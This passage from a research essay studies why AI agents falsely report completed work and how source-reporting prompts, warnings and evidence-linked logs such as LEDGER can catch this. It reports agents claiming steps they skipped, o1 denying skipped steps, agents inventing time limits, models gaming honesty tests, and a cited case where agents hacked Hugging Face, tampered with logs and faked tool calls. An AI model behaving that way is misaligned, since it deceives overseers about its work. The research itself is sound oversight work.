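| Source confusion | Removed | Both groups | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.09 | −0.29 |
| Source confusion | Visible | Both groups | 0.98 | 0.02 | 4.11 | 0.00 |
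| Learned misreporting | Visible | Creditable | 0.98 | 0.40 | 2.31 | −0.90 |
| Learned misreporting | Visible | Embarrassing | 0.60 | 0.02 | 2.31 | 0.90 |

If agents confuse sources, restoring the record should greatly increase discrimination, and the criterion should be the same for creditable and embarrassing steps. Without the record, agents should claim to have performed planned steps most often, imagined ones less often and unmentioned ones least, because planned steps leave the most text resembling the act and unmentioned ones the least. If agents have learned to misreport, the criterion should be negative for creditable steps and positive for embarrassing ones, even when the record is visible. They should also deny some embarrassing acts that they performed.

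In a more extreme form of learned misreporting, the record has no effect and only the notice determines the answers. $H$ and $F$ would then be equal, giving a $d'$ of 0. The combined explanation instead predicts that the "not run" lines in the third copy should remove most false claims about creditable steps, because a strong readiness to say "done" would prevail only when nothing contradicts it.

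The final reports need to be scored separately from the answers to the questions. An agent might claim in its report to have done every step that would earn credit, then answer the questions almost perfectly. That would show that the information was available but the request for a report did not lead the agent to use it. Whether the agent knew the report was false when it wrote it would still be unknown.

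With 50 planned steps in each group, the gap between 0.40 and 0.02 would be about five times its standard error if the answers were independent. Answers from the same session probably aren't, so the researchers would need many more sessions than this calculation suggests. A model may also recognise the notice as a test of honesty, and would then look more honest than it is in ordinary work. Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes recognised a stated conflict between a grader and a user as a trap and chose the answer they thought the evaluator wanted.

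### Asking for sources and warning about errors

In 1989 Lindsay and Johnson found that asking people where they remembered an item from could prevent some memory errors. People saw a scene and then read a misleading description of it. Those who answered yes or no to whether an item had been in the scene tended to accept items that only the text had mentioned. Those who had to say where each item came from did not show this tendency. Both groups read the text soon after seeing the scene, so the method may work less well after a long delay, when people remember less about where items came from.

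For an agent, the equivalent would be a report form on which it marks, for each step, whether it saw the result, was told the result by a subagent, planned the step or skipped it. Nobody has tested exactly this form. In the closest test, Sethi and colleagues required an "OK" or "FAILED" line before each answer. Their instruction listed what counted as a failure, including empty, redacted and unreadable results. Of 688 questions, 92 changed from a dishonest answer to an honest one, and one changed from honest to dishonest.

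The instruction also worked when they added it to the standard prompts of three agent frameworks. In CrewAI, dishonest answers fell from 28% to 6% on the topics they held back for testing. In LlamaIndex they fell from 13% to 4%, and in smolagents from 12% to 6%. None of the nine frameworks they examined included instructions for what the model should do when a tool failed.

But every tool in the benchmark failed, so a model that always wrote "FAILED" would have earned a perfect score. The results therefore can't show whether the instruction helped the model tell failed tool calls from successful ones or only made it more likely to report failure. Researchers could find out by including tools that work and counting how often the model wrongly calls their results unusable.

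A required statement is less useful if only one answer lets the agent finish. Greenblatt used a program that kept an agent from finishing until it wrote a sentence such as "I have thoroughly completed the task and gone through the entire checklist". The agent sometimes wrote the sentence when it was false. Unlike Greenblatt's sentence, the status line gave the model an honest way to continue after a failure. That may explain part of the difference, though Greenblatt's tasks were also much longer and harder.

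Models sometimes report falsely even when an honest answer is available. When Halstead and Westover explicitly asked o1 whether it had skipped any steps, it almost never admitted doing so. The model had only its own reasoning to go on, with no tool result to contradict its claim.

In *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event*, people watched videos of several similar missions and then read a report that could contain errors. Some of them then read a warning that such reports can contain mistakes, along with an instruction to rely only on their memory of the first mission. The warning made them less likely to accept false details in a recognition test.

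By contrast, an agent should rely on its record rather than on what seems familiar. A warning could say, "Your plan and earlier messages may describe work that you did not do. Report only steps whose results you can find." This might be enough if the agent has simply failed to look at the record. If training has made it ready to claim success, a general warning may only shift its criterion, as Ana's manager shifted hers. Greenblatt gave agents strong instructions to be thorough and to resist stopping early, but the agents often ignored these instructions or invented time limits as an excuse.

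### Checking claims against logged evidence

Another approach is to link an agent's claims to the evidence in its log instead of relying on the agent's judgment about what it did. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) describe such a system in *LEDGER*. They built it for OpenAI's Codex, and it runs alongside the agent.

The system first copies the session's messages, tool calls and results without interpreting them. A second model then groups these records into units of work, such as a command and its output, and groups those units into phases such as inspecting, editing and testing. It also adds labelled links to show that a command "produces" a file, a test has "checked" a change, or a result "supports" a claim. A person can follow these links from a sentence in the final report back to the original output.

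In one trial, a coding agent added a function to a software library, and the first version passed its tests. The agent then noticed a case it had not handled, added a fix and a new test, and ran the tests again. The final report mentioned one passing test run, which was true but could leave a reader unsure what the agent had tested. The linked log showed which run had covered which behaviour.

Kim and colleagues present two such trials but don't measure whether their system helps people catch false claims. The copied records are fully reliable, but a model chooses the groups and links and may get them wrong. For example, it could link the claim "I ran the test suite" to last month's saved test log, repeating the agent's source error. The system therefore lets people inspect the original records.

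Claims about a whole set of items need a further check. In the 40-file example, "I reviewed all 40 files" would have links to 38 real results and might look well supported. A reviewer would notice the problem only by looking for the two missing links. A program can do this without interpreting anything. If $R$ is the set of files the user asked for and $O$ is the set the agent opened, the program computes

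$$M = R \setminus O$$

and adds the files in $M$ to the report as unopened. This also turns a silent omission into an explicit signal. Sethi and colleagues suggest a similar change for tools, in which the software would detect an empty or redacted result and return "error" instead of "ok". Neither measure shows that the agent understood what it read, and some work has no fixed list to compare with.

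These checks can catch false claims whether the cause is confusion or training, as long as the agent can't alter the log. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by the research organisation METR into an incident in which OpenAI agents hacked the company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. The agents expected a scorer to inspect their logs and tried ways of tampering with those logs. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.
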